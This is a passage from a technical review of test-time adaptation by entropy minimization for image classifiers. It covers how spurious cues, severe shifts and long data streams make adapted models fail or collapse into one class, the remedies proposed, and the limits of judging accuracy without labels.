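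Narrowing the spread lowers the average loss if the loss curves upward near μ, because its value at the center is then lower than the average of its values on either side (Jensen's inequality). If the loss curves downward there, narrowing the spread raises the average. Two-class entropy curves downward for logit gaps below 1.54 and upward above that.

This table shows the effect for a cue that adds +1 to half of the scores and −1 to the other half:

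| Score from the signal alone | Entropy without the cue | Average entropy with the cue | Removing the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.58 | raises entropy |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.53 | raises entropy |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.39 | lowers entropy |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.23 | lowers entropy |

Inputs with a strong signal push the spurious feature's weight down, and inputs with a weak signal push it up. The model stops using the feature if the strong-signal inputs have the larger total effect.

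The stand-in e^(−|z|) bends upward everywhere except at its peak at zero, so the cue lowers its average only when the random part carries many scores close to or across the boundary. Let σ be the standard deviation of the cue's contribution. Chen and colleagues prove that an input favors a smaller cue weight whenever |μ| exceeds

σ² + σ √(2 log(3.19/σ))

for σ up to 3.19. This is about 0.44 for σ = 0.17 and 2.5 for σ = 1. The more a model relies on the cue, the stronger the signal has to be before an input helps to remove it.

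### What the theorem requires

The main theorem says that the length of w₂ falls below any chosen ε after a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε). With a finite sample, the number of unlabeled inputs must grow like 1/ε⁴, so halving the remaining weight can take 16 times as much data. It has two main assumptions:

- **Separation:** The signal is a mixture of single-peaked clouds that are neither too wide nor too abrupt, and some classifier that ignores the spurious feature has a low loss on them. This is a version of the cluster conditions discussed earlier.
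- **A decent start:** The source model's w₁ has a length of at least 1/2, the cue's contribution to the score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.17, and the average loss on the target data is low.

Neither assumption involves the target labels. The loss is the same for w and −w, so a classifier that gets every label wrong can satisfy both assumptions. It would stop using the cue and still get every label wrong. The theorem therefore guarantees only that w₂ shrinks, not that accuracy improves. A second theorem guarantees the best possible classifier, but it covers only a one-dimensional signal with one Gaussian cloud per class, and it requires the source model's target error to be below a fixed limit.

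Chen and colleagues justify the assumptions with two counterexamples. In one, the source model ignores the signal (w₁ = 0). The cue alone determines every score, so increasing the cue weight moves every prediction away from the boundary and lowers the loss. This model is 50% accurate, so the requirement that the source model start with decent accuracy rules it out.

In the other case, the source model is accurate. Suppose 95 of 100 images have a signal score of 12 and five have a score of 0, while the cue adds +1 or −1 at random. The model gets 97 or 98 images right, and the average entropy is only 0.03. But when entropy is the loss, confident predictions have almost no gradient. The five uncertain images push the cue's weight up with a total gradient of 0.98, while the 95 confident ones push it down with a total of 0.007, so the model relies more and more on the cue.

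To avoid this, the target data must include images on which the model is confident enough that the gradient favors removing the cue, but not so confident that the gradient vanishes. The assumption about the shape of the clouds guarantees that such images exist.

### Tests on digits and faces

In a simulation that matched the theory, with two signal features and two spurious ones, entropy minimization reduced the weights on both spurious features from 0.33 to 0. Target accuracy rose from 95.9% to 97.5%, the best possible.

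Hard pseudo-labels gave the same result in this simulation. The theorem covers them only if the model relabels after every gradient step, but here the model trained for 50 passes through the data before relabeling and still behaved much as it did with entropy minimization. On colored digits, relabeling 3, 6 or 30 times over 300 passes also raised accuracy, though entropy minimization reached a higher accuracy in the same time.

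Chen and colleagues then tested neural networks on images, where the cue isn't a separate input. In the digit tests, they colored handwritten digits from MNIST so that the color usually matched the class in the source data but was random in the target data. In the face test, they trained a network to predict gender from CelebA photographs in which every man was blond and no woman was.

| Task | How often the cue follows the label in the source data | Target accuracy before | Target accuracy after |
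|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (CelebA) | always | 81% | 88% |
| Digits, two classes | 80% | 94% | 96% |
| Digits, ten classes | 95% | 82% | 91% |
| Digits, ten classes | 97% | 72% | 67% |

(For the digits, the remaining images got a random color, which could also match by chance.)

The last two rows differ only slightly in their source data, but adaptation helped in one and hurt in the other. At 97%, the source model was right on 98% of new source images but only 72% of target images, because it had learned to rely more on color. Color was equally uninformative in both target datasets, so this failure came from the source model.

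The face test is further from test-time adaptation than the digit tests because the network kept training on the labeled source photographs while it minimized entropy on 57,000 unlabeled target ones. The target photographs also kept CelebA's usual relationship between hair color and gender, so the cue was not strictly independent of the label. Still, most of the corrected mistakes came from the cue. A random sample consisted mainly of blond women, non-blond men, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles.

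Chen and colleagues checked the mechanism more closely on the two-class digits. They gave each of 10,000 test digits 1,000 random colors and recorded how far the score favored the right class. The theory predicts that adaptation keeps a digit's average score on the same side of the boundary, moves it further from the boundary, and reduces the variation between colors. This happened for 93% of the digits.

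Adaptation corrected the model's predictions on 349 digits and made them wrong on 86 others. After adaptation, the model tends to classify a digit correctly in every color if it already did so in most colors, and incorrectly in every color if it was wrong in most. This is the majority condition applied to the different colorings of one digit.

### Confident mistakes

Average accuracy can hide what happens to inputs for which the spurious feature is misleading, so researchers split the data into groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as all inputs that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, and evaluates a model by its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

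A common benchmark is Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, the background is uncorrelated with the class. For waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the background suggests the wrong class.

In *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024), Lee, Jung and colleagues sorted the predictions in the worst Waterbirds group by entropy. The quarter with the lowest entropy was the least accurate, the opposite of the pattern that motivated Tent. Heat maps showed that the model focused on the bird when its very confident predictions were right and more on the background when they were wrong.

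This reversal makes sense in a group where the signal and the cue disagree, because the cue lowers the model's confidence when it is right and raises it when it is wrong. If a waterbird adds 3 to the score and the land behind it subtracts 1, the model predicts "waterbird" with 88% confidence. If a small waterbird adds only 0.5 and the land subtracts 5, the model predicts "landbird" with 99% confidence.

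Lee and colleagues also measured how well entropy ranks predictions by reliability. They started with the lowest-entropy predictions, added the rest in order of increasing entropy, and averaged the error rate over the resulting sets. In the worst group, this average was 56%. A random ranking would have given about 35%, the group's overall error rate, so the confident predictions were less reliable than predictions chosen at random.

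### When does an image do harm?

Lee and colleagues analyze a linear classifier whose inputs are separate factors, such as a bird's shape and the background, each with a value between 0 and 1. They call an image harmful if a step of entropy minimization on it narrows the gap between the average logits of the two classes.

Let v(x) be the factors of an image and ŷ its predicted class, +1 or −1. The entropy step changes the classifier's weights in the direction ŷ·v(x), because it strengthens the current prediction. The gap between the average logits therefore changes in proportion to

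ŷ v(x) · (v̄₊ − v̄₋)

where v̄₊ and v̄₋ are the average factors of the two true classes in the target data. The image is harmful if this number is negative.

For example, suppose that the shape factor averages 0.8 for waterbirds and 0.2 for landbirds. In one target dataset, water is behind 10% of the waterbirds and 90% of the landbirds, so the cue is reversed. In another, it is behind half of each class. For images that the model predicts to be waterbirds, the formula gives:

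| Image | Shape, water | Cue reversed | Cue uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0.8, 0 | +0.48 | +0.48 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.8, 1 | −0.32 | +0.48 |
| Landbird on water | 0.2, 1 | −0.68 | +0.12 |

When the cue is reversed, minimizing entropy on even a correct prediction can be harmful, because it can strengthen the weight on water. Entropy can't be used to detect this, since it depends only on the total score and not on which factors produced it.

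By this condition, none of the three images is harmful when the cue is uninformative, so the condition doesn't fully explain the problem on Waterbirds, where the test backgrounds are uninformative overall. An entropy step on the landbird on water still increases the weight on water. The added weight doesn't change the difference between the class averages, but it spreads out the scores within each class, which can push more waterbirds on land across the decision boundary.

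### Testing a prediction by destroying the object

The condition depends on the true classes, so it can't be checked during adaptation. Lee and colleagues offer *DeYO* ("Destroy Your Object") as a practical substitute. It cuts the image into 16 patches, shuffles them, and measures how much the probability of the predicted class drops. Shuffling destroys the bird's shape but leaves most of the water recognizable. If the probability barely changes, the prediction probably relied on the background, so *DeYO* doesn't use that image for adaptation.

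The next table compares it with Tent and with EATA and SAR, two methods that learn only from low-entropy images. This version of the colored digits has two classes, and the color matches the class for 80% of the training images but only 10% of the test images, so the cue is reversed at test time.

| | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Colored digits, average | Colored digits, worst group |
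|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2% | 64.9% | 63.4% | 20.1% |
| Tent | 83.0% | 54.1% | 57.1% | 9.8% |
| EATA | 82.4% | 52.4% | 60.8% | 18.0% |
| SAR | 82.6% | 53.4% | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| *DeYO* | 87.4% | 73.9% | 78.2% | 67.4% |

On Waterbirds, Tent's average accuracy hardly changed, but its worst-group accuracy fell by 11 points. Choosing low-entropy images didn't help, as one would expect if the most confident predictions in the worst group are the least accurate. In a separate Waterbirds comparison, removing the entropy filter from *DeYO* and keeping only the shuffling test raised accuracy from 73.1% to 76.0%.

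The shuffling test adds the information that shape matters and background doesn't, which entropy lacks. This is reasonable for birds and digits, but *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* points out that some images are recognizable mainly by texture or fine detail, and the test could misjudge these.

That 2026 paper repeated the comparison and got similar results for Tent. Worst-group accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.0% on Waterbirds and from 20.1% to 9.0% on the colored digits, although average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 81.8% to 83.6%. The paper's own method, which raises entropy on predictions that are probably wrong, reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.5% on Waterbirds and 68.8% on the colored digits. Most of the improvement came from choosing which images to learn from. On the colored digits, leaving out the entropy-raising step lowered average accuracy only from 82.1% to 80.7%.

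### Is the entropy step to blame?

Tent also re-estimates the normalization statistics, so its drop in accuracy on Waterbirds may not all come from lowering entropy. Zhao and colleagues tested the parts separately. They chose the learning rate and the number of steps using the true test labels, so their results are close to the best each method can do.

| | Worst-group error, Waterbirds | Error, colored digits |
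|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 85.6% |
| New normalization statistics only | 38.1% | 83.9% |
| Tent, reset after every batch | 37.7% | 83.9% |
| Tent, without resets | 24.2% | 84.3% |

On Waterbirds, the new statistics alone increased the worst-group error by nine points, and continued entropy minimization then brought it below its original level. This agrees with the theorem for an uninformative cue but supports it only weakly, because the settings were chosen using the labels, which can itself remove harmful updates. Zhao and colleagues call this way of choosing settings impractical. Only two methods reliably lowered the worst-group error on Waterbirds, and neither minimizes entropy.

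Even with labels available for tuning, every method tested on the colored digits had at least 67% error, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The unadapted model had 85.6% error, so swapping its two class names would have reduced its error to 14.4%, but the swap would not change the entropy of its predictions.

### Uninformative and reversed cues

A model with one signal and one cue shows how these findings fit together. Let both be +1 or −1, with the signal always matching the true class, and let the logit gap be

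z = a × signal + b × cue

The table shows the average entropy pull on the two weights. The cue matches the class in half of the target images when it is uninformative and in 10% when it is reversed.

| Source model | Cue in the target data | Starting accuracy | Pull on signal weight a | Pull on cue weight b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2, b = 1 | uninformative | 100% | +0.17 | −0.03 |
| a = 2, b = 1 | reversed | 100% | +0.19 | −0.16 |
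| a = 1, b = 2 | uninformative | 50% | −0.03 | +0.17 |
| a = 1, b = 2 | reversed | 10% | −0.16 | +0.19 |

In this example, whether entropy minimization removes or strengthens reliance on the cue depends on which feature the source model relies on more. A model that relies mainly on the signal stops using the cue in both target datasets, and does so about five times as fast if the cue is reversed. A model that relies mainly on the cue comes to rely on it more in both.

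Relying on the cue hurts accuracy more if the cue is reversed in the target data than if it is uninformative. A model that ends up using only the cue is right half the time if the cue is uninformative and 10% of the time if it is reversed. A model that relies on the cue only partly can still start out fairly accurate if the cue is uninformative, because the cue points to the right label on half the images. If the cue is reversed, the same model may already be wrong on most of the target data.

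This fits most of the results. In Chen and colleagues' digits, color was uninformative, and adaptation helped the models that started at 82% and 94% accuracy but not the one that started at 72%. On the reversed digits, the model started with a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, so it was already following color in most of the images where color was misleading, and Tent made this worse.

Waterbirds falls in between. Its cue is uninformative, and the model had high average accuracy but classified about two thirds of the worst group correctly. The results depend on the group, the normalization statistics and the settings. The simple model can't reproduce this, because its signal is equally strong in every image.

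Lee and colleagues argue that the earlier theory is hard to apply because it requires an accurate source model and a spurious feature that is absent from the target data. The theory actually allows the feature to be present if it is independent of the label, but that is still a strong requirement. People deploying a model usually don't know which cues it relies on, let alone whether those cues are still correlated with the label.

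The source model also matters when the shift doesn't involve spurious features. Zhao and colleagues adapted many versions of a ResNet-26, saved at different points in its training, to CIFAR-10-C. The versions that were more accurate on the corrupted images before adaptation were also more accurate afterward. Models trained with strong image augmentation also started out more accurate on these images, but adaptation improved them less.

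### Estimating the new correlation instead

Unlabeled data can also correct for a changed cue without making the model more confident. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) treats each combination of label and cue, such as "waterbird on land", as its own class and assumes that only the frequencies of these combinations change. Existing methods for changed class frequencies can then adjust the predictions.

For example, suppose that landbirds and waterbirds are equally common and that 95% of each are on the matching background in the source data. A land background then favors "landbird" by 19 to 1. If the bird's shape favors "waterbird" by 8 to 1, the model still predicts "landbird", by 19 to 8. If the background is uninformative in the target data, the correct odds are 8 to 1 for "waterbird". If the correlation is reversed, so that 95% of each are on the opposite background, the correct odds are 152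 to 1 for "waterbird".

The same correction works whether the cue is uninformative or reversed, and it can change a confident prediction without relying on that prediction being right. It requires a model that recognizes the combinations, so someone has to label the cue in the source data. It also assumes that the images within each combination look the same as before, which wouldn't be true if the new photographs were also foggy.

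## Why do severe shifts and long adaptation end in a single predicted class?

Tent failed in one of its original experiments, where adapting a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) to photographs of house numbers (SVHN) raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%. In the opposite direction, one pass of Tent cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. Adapting from MNIST to SVHN was still possible, since two methods that also train on the labeled MNIST digits reached errors of 45.5% and 38.7%.

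Later researchers recorded the classes that failing models predict, which an error rate doesn't show. They often found that a model predicts the same class for nearly every input.

### A skew before the first step

Nielen and colleagues argue that this collapse starts before adaptation does. Their main example uses microscope images of breast cancer tissue from five hospitals, each with its own scanner and staining procedure. A model has to classify each image as normal or tumor. They trained a ResNet-50 on images from hospital 2, ran entropy minimization on images from another hospital, and counted the predictions on images held out from adaptation. They repeated the test with a network trained on ImageNet and adapted to corrupted photographs. The table shows the results for one class in each test.

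| Target data | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Severe fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Nielen and colleagues call the gap between the true and predicted class shares prediction bias. Adaptation reduced this bias or left it small when it was small at the start, but drove it to its maximum when it was large. They suggest that fog makes many photographs look like geysers to the network.

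The hospital figures fit the majority condition from earlier in this report. At hospital 5, where the transfer failed, the source model called 85.0% of the images normal when only 49.6% were, so it must have mislabeled at least 70% of the tumor images. At hospital 4, where the transfer recovered, the same calculation gives a minimum of 26%, so the source model may have labeled most of the tumor images correctly.

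In their explanation, a shift moves the embeddings but not the boundary set by the frozen final layer. If the tumor images cross the boundary, they merge with the normal ones into one large group. Entropy minimization then moves this group further from the boundary, as it would any other group. Tumor images still on the correct side resemble those that crossed, so they receive similar updates and cross too. Each step starts from more skewed predictions than the last, as in the six-point example after the larger shift.

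Kang and Guo proved a version of the final stage. Suppose that every input in a batch has the same top class. An input's entropy is the weighted average of −log p_c over all classes, and the top class has the smallest of these values, so the top probability is at least e^(−H). Averaging over the batch gives

average probability of the shared class ≥ exp(−average entropy)

Once the predictions share a class, lowering the entropy can only collapse them into that class, because it must have at least 61% of the probability at an average entropy of 0.5 and at least 90% at 0.1.

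They also showed how a shift can produce such a batch in models like CLIP. If all the image embeddings lie within a distance ε of one direction, and the class whose name embedding is closest to that direction leads the next by ρ in similarity, the average probability of that class is at least

1 − (K − 1) exp(−(ρ − 2ε)/τ)

where K is the number of classes, τ is the model's temperature and ρ must exceed 2ε. With ten classes, ρ = 0.10, ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the bound is 98%. Both results assume complete agreement within the batch. The fog test started far from that, with a quarter of the images classified as geysers, so the theorems don't explain how the model got from 25.5% to the point where they apply.

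### Repairing the model before it adapts

The table could also mean that a severe shift causes both the skew and the collapse, without one leading to the other. Niu and colleagues provide a better test, because they changed the starting state directly. Inequity, their measure of class bias in the embeddings, was already larger under more severe noise before any adaptation. They trained a ResNet-50 facing severe Gaussian noise, with images arriving in class order, for a few steps to reduce inequity and redundancy before starting Tent.

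| Repair steps before Tent | Accuracy with Tent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 5.1% |
| 4 | 16.3% |
| 6 | 33.5% |

The unadapted model classified 17.9% of these images correctly. Six repair steps turned a collapse into a large gain, with the same loss and the same kind of noise afterward. This is good evidence that the initial state of the embeddings matters, but weaker evidence for class bias in particular, because the repair also reduced redundancy, which can improve accuracy by itself.

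### Long streams

A model can also collapse slowly, on data where adaptation helps at first. Earlier benchmarks were too short to show this reliably, so Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built one in *RDumb* with 7.5 million images per run, ten times the previous length. Each image has two corruptions, and one gradually replaces the other, as when fog turns to rain. They adjusted the severities to keep an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy roughly constant throughout a run, because sudden changes in difficulty had obscured slow declines in earlier tests.

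The table gives average accuracy at the three difficulty levels. The filtered entropy loss in the last two rows skips uncertain predictions and those that resemble the average of the model's past predictions.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| New normalization statistics only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 0.41% | 0.22% | 0.14% |
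| Filtered entropy | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.23% |
| Filtered entropy, reset every 1,000 steps | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Press and colleagues use "collapse" for any accuracy below that of the unadapted model, which is broader than predicting a single class. But with 1,000 classes, a model that always gives the same answer is right 0.1% of the time, and several of these figures are close to that.

Re-estimating the normalization statistics raised accuracy at every level, so Tent's decline came from its gradient steps. The conjugate pseudo-label method did even worse than Tent, although for a standard classifier it amounts to minimizing entropy with a temperature. Its learning rate was four times as high, which may explain the difference.

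Long adaptation alone doesn't cause collapse, since Tent stays stable on CIFAR-10. But a collapsed model rarely recovers, even on easier images. Niu and colleagues ran *DeYO*, which tests predictions by shuffling image patches, on a ResNet-50 through 15 corruptions in a row without resets. Accuracy was between 42% and 48% on the three noise corruptions, 7.4% on the first blur and 0.4% on the next. It stayed near 0.1% on all the remaining corruptions, including brightness changes, where the unadapted model was right 69.2% of the time. When a model is certain of one class for every input, its entropy gradient is almost zero, so further adaptation barely changes it.

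### Resetting

The remedy in the last row of the table is to restore the original parameters every 1,000 steps. On the medium benchmark, this raised the accuracy of filtered entropy from 1.1% to 38.9%. The images, the loss and the rest of the method were unchanged, so the harm must build up in the parameters over many steps.

Resetting sacrifices little accuracy because adaptation is fast. On separate tuning data, accuracy with the filtered loss peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was similar for resets every 500 steps (46.0%), 1,000 steps (46.7%) and 2,000 steps (46.4%). Resetting every 125 steps gave only 42.1%, because too much of the run went to relearning.

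Resetting can't help if the original model is a poor starting point for adaptation. On the hard benchmark, a Swin transformer was right 9.3% of the time without adaptation and 8.0% with resets. Resets can also come too late. In Nielen and colleagues' fog test, Tent's predictions concentrated on one class within a few hundred batches, so a reset after 1,000 batches would not have prevented it. Niu and colleagues instead reset the model when the running average of entropy becomes abnormally low, which is typical of a collapsed model.

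### A model with two parameters

Press and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy with a very small classifier on two Gaussian clouds in two dimensions, one per class. The model has a normalization layer with one scale per channel, γ₁ and γ₂, followed by logistic regression. They trained it on clean data, then rotated the data by 20 degrees and added noise, mostly in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one that separates the classes. They then used Tent to adapt only the two scales for 60,000 steps.

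Accuracy rose and stayed high with a noise variance of 4, but with a variance of 25 it rose and then collapsed. The rotation had left the classifier pointing slightly the wrong way, and adaptation turned it toward the best direction. With strong noise, adaptation kept turning it past that direction, because using the noise was another way to make predictions confident.

We can see why by writing out the logit gap. Each channel carries the class signal s mixed with the perpendicular component n, roughly as s + n in one channel and s − n in the other. Leaving out the normalization, the gap is

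z = γ₁(s + n) + γ₂(s − n) = (γ₁ + γ₂)s + (γ₁ − γ₂)n

If the scales are equal, the noise cancels. Entropy minimization can move z away from zero by increasing either the sum of the scales or the difference between them. Suppose the signal s is ±1, the sum is 1 and the difference is 0.1. If the noise n is ±2, the entropy pull is 0.19 on the sum and 0.04 on the difference, so the signal stays dominant. If n is ±5, the pulls are 0.17 and 0.27, so the difference grows faster. Once five times the difference exceeds the sum, the noise determines every prediction.

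This small model has equal numbers of both classes and noise that favors neither, so it fails without any initial skew toward one class. Prediction bias therefore can't be the only cause of low accuracy. The errors come from the classifier relying on the wrong direction in the data, which is more like the spurious-feature failures in the previous section than the hospital example.

The scales also grow during adaptation. Press and colleagues found the same growth in all layers of a ResNet-50 adapting without resets. It became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as a warning. Penalizing changes to the weights did not reliably prevent collapse. A vision transformer with such a penalty reached 38.5% accuracy on the medium benchmark, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, and doubling the penalty's strength lowered it to 16.5%.

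### Giving every predicted class equal weight

If collapse happens because one predicted class dominates the updates, reducing that class's influence should prevent it. Nielen and colleagues tested this by dividing each input's entropy by K times the share of inputs that the model currently assigns to the same class:

loss for input x = H(p(x)) / (K × share of x's predicted class)

With two classes and 85% of predictions "normal", an image the model calls normal gets a weight of 0.59 and one it calls a tumor gets 3.33, so both predicted classes have the same total weight. The method estimates the shares from a running average over batches, since a batch of 64 images is too small to estimate the shares of 1,000 classes.

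In the six-point example after the shift of 1.2, this weighting changes the sum of the pulls from +0.12 to −0.44. The boundary then moves right instead of left and stops in the gap between the classes, where it classifies all six points correctly.

On the hospital images, the average accuracy over all pairs of hospitals was 87.4% without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with the weighting. On many pairs, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is what a model would get by always predicting the same class. This did not happen on any pair with the weighting. The fog test began with the same skew toward geysers, but the skew had disappeared after about 400 batches.

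These results support the claim that a dominant class drives the collapse, since the weighting keeps the entropy loss and discards no inputs. But the weighting also adds information, because it assumes that the predicted classes should count equally, and the true classes in these hospital datasets are about equally common.

The same experiments also suggest that the classes stayed largely separate, rather than merging, in many of the hospital transfers. Nielen and colleagues report how often a model gives a random tumor image a higher tumor score than a random normal image. For the unadapted ResNet-50 this was 97.0% on average, although its accuracy was only 87.4%, so many of the errors came from a boundary in the wrong place. The weighting raised the figure only to 98.8%, so it mainly moved the embeddings back to the right sides of the boundary. Tent lowered it to 93.9%.

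### Rewarding varied predictions

An older remedy adds a term that rewards varied predictions within a batch. The term comes from mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Pick one of the B inputs in a batch at random and let the model draw a class from its probabilities for that input. If we don't know which input it was, the class has the probabilities p̄, the average of the batch's predictions, and our uncertainty is H(p̄). Once we know the input, the uncertainty is H(p_i), which averages (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i). The mutual information between input and class is the difference:

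I = H(p̄) − (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i)

Maximizing the mutual information I lowers the entropy of each prediction, as Tent does, and also raises the entropy of the average prediction. Confidently giving every input the same class is the easiest way to minimize prediction entropy, but it makes both entropies zero, so I = 0, its lowest possible value. I reaches its highest possible value, log K, when the model is confident and divides the inputs equally among K classes.

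The gradient shows how this can change an individual answer. With two classes, the entropy pull on the logit gap z was z p(1 − p), which always points away from 50%. For mutual information, the pull becomes

(z − m) p(1 − p), where m = log(p̄ / (1 − p̄))

Mutual information moves the dividing point from 50% to the average prediction. Suppose the average over a batch of tissue images is 85% normal, so m = 1.73, and one image has a 60% probability of being normal. Entropy minimization pushes its prediction toward normal with a strength of 0.10. Mutual information pushes it toward tumor with a strength of 0.32, because 60% is below the batch average. Unlike entropy minimization, mutual information can push an input away from its top class.

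Mummadi and colleagues use a more general term that keeps the average prediction close to an assumed class distribution. If that distribution is uniform, this is the same as maximizing the entropy of the average prediction, H(p̄). Tent omits this term.

Niu and colleagues compared Tent with and without the balance term on severe ImageNet-C corruptions, with images in random order. They also tested their own alternative, which penalizes inequity in the embeddings.

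| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 30.6% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 25.1% | 47.9% |
| Tent with the balance term | 38.2% | 53.8% |
| Tent with the inequity penalty | 48.9% | 59.3% |

Both additions prevent much of the damage, which again suggests that class bias is a cause. But a balanced set of predictions can still be wrong. On the easy version of the long benchmark, Mummadi and colleagues' method averaged 22.2% accuracy, below the unadapted model's 34.1%, even though it includes the balance term and freezes the last layer. The results varied widely between runs. Swapping the names of two equally common classes doesn't change mutual information, so the balance term can't penalize this error.

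### When balance does harm

A balance term can create errors when it assumes the wrong class mix. If 85% of a hospital's tissue images really are normal, the pull toward tumor in the example above creates errors. *ZeroSiam* and other methods that don't assume a particular class mix avoid this problem. *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) found the same sensitivity in a related task, labeling a whole dataset without any human labels. Its method needed a balance term to avoid putting everything in one class. The term's strength hardly mattered on 21 balanced datasets, but on five imbalanced ones a strong term could hurt, and choosing the right strength improved the results.

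The order of the data can also violate the assumption. When images arrive in class order, a batch may contain only dogs, and the model should predict one class for all of them. In this setting, Nielen and colleagues' weighting with a short running average reached 42.2% with a vision transformer, compared with 53.0% for plain Tent. A longer average, which includes more of the earlier batches, raised it to 56.2%.

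Small batches are a problem even if the classes are balanced overall. For the average of 64 predictions to be uniform over 1,000 classes, each class can have a total probability of only 0.064 across the batch, so no image can have a confident prediction. Niu and colleagues found that the term lowered accuracy on some corruptions where Tent alone did not collapse, and they attribute this to the loss of confidence. Their inequity penalty avoids this problem because it applies to the average embedding, which can have an uncertain prediction while the individual images have confident ones.

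Maximizing mutual information also becomes less effective as collapse gets worse, when it is most needed. Kang and Guo point out that mutual information equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prediction and p̄, so both it and its gradient approach zero as the predictions become alike. They add a term that pulls p̄ toward a reference distribution, which still works if all the predictions are identical. Using the average of the model's own outputs as the reference lowered accuracy sharply, because that average already contains the bias. They instead estimate the reference from the order in which the model ranks the classes for each image, which exaggerates the bias less than the probabilities do.

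### Breaking the shortcut

*ZeroSiam* prevents collapse without assuming anything about the class mix. It inserts a small extra layer, called the predictor, between the embedding and the frozen final layer. Each embedding then gives two predictions, p^o with the predictor and p^r without it. The loss is

H(p^o) + D(p^o, p^r)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions added together. The gradient does not pass through p^r in the second term, so that term pulls p^o toward p^r and not the reverse. The model's answers come from p^r.

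The reasoning is that a model collapses through simple changes, such as enlarging all logits or adding a constant in favor of one class. A single layer can learn these changes, so the predictor picks them up quickly. This makes p^o differ from p^r, and the penalty on that difference resists further movement in the same direction. Consistent with this, the predictor, which initially leaves embeddings unchanged, moved further from its starting point when the stream of images was more imbalanced. Under certain assumptions, a theorem in the same paper shows that the entropy settles above zero, which rules out a model that is certain of one class for every input.

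A test with a vision transformer makes this explanation less convincing. On severe corruptions with images in class order, Tent reached 47.3% and *ZeroSiam* 64.1%. A version of *ZeroSiam* with a fixed random predictor, which can't learn shortcuts, still reached 60.7%. About four fifths of the gain therefore came from having two different predictions and penalizing the gap between them. A deeper predictor did no better than a single layer.

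*ZeroSiam* also shows that an initial skew doesn't make collapse inevitable. Its method starts from the same biased model as Tent and doesn't correct the class shares directly, yet it usually avoids runaway collapse. Together with the experiment in which Niu and colleagues repaired the model first, this suggests that a fast collapse requires both an initially biased model and an unopposed entropy loss.

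The hardest test adapted each network only on images that the unadapted model got wrong, one at a time, at the highest severity. Averaged over five networks, accuracy on the full set was 29.0% without adaptation, 21.7% with Tent and 52.0% with *ZeroSiam*. *The Entropy Enigma* found that Tent could learn from such images under moderate noise. Under severe corruption it usually can't, but the gain with *ZeroSiam* means that these images still contain enough information to improve the model.

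## Can you tell without labels whether lower entropy has helped?

You can't tell from entropy alone, nor from any other measurement on unlabeled data unless you assume something about the shift. Under assumptions that often hold, several methods estimate accuracy to within a few percentage points on standard benchmarks. The hardest case for these methods is a model whose mistakes are confident and stable.

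### Why the entropy curve is no guide

Entropy falls whether adaptation succeeds or fails, so the run with the lowest entropy can be the worst. On CIFAR-100-C, the lowest-entropy Tent run in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* had 5.3% accuracy, compared with 53.6% for the unadapted model and 60.2% for the best run. With EATA, which filters its inputs, lower entropy went with higher accuracy up to a point and then with gradually lower accuracy, so no entropy value clearly marks where to stop.

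Cluster tightness has the same problem, since it rises in both phases of adaptation. The distance between the clusters and the training embeddings distinguishes the phases better, but measuring it requires training data, which someone adapting a deployed model usually doesn't have.

### Why assumptions are unavoidable

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on estimating accuracy without target labels. Suppose we know the exact source distribution, including its labels, and the exact distribution of target inputs. We can still determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if our assumptions about the shift leave a single possible rule for labeling the target inputs. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best classifier.

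In a small version of their example, a model labels every animal with pointed ears a cat and every animal with floppy ears a dog. The source data contain 50 cats, 45 with pointed ears, and 50 dogs, 20 with pointed ears, so the model is 75% accurate on these data. In 100 unlabeled target photographs, 80 animals have pointed ears and 20 have floppy ears.

| Assumption about the shift | Correct "cat" answers | Correct "dog" answers | Accuracy |
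|---|---|---|---|
| A pointed-eared animal is as likely to be a cat as before | 55.4 of 80 | 17.1 of 20 | 72.5% |
| Cats and dogs look the same as before, but their proportions changed | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 84% |

Both assumptions are common and fit the photographs equally well. If the pointed-eared animals were all dogs of a new breed, accuracy would be at most 20%. But the model's predictions and their entropy would be the same in all three cases.

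### Estimates from confidence

The simplest way to estimate accuracy on the target data without labels is to use average confidence, the mean probability of the top class. This estimate is right if the model is calibrated on the target data. Another method, difference of confidence, takes the accuracy on source data and subtracts the drop in average confidence from source to target.

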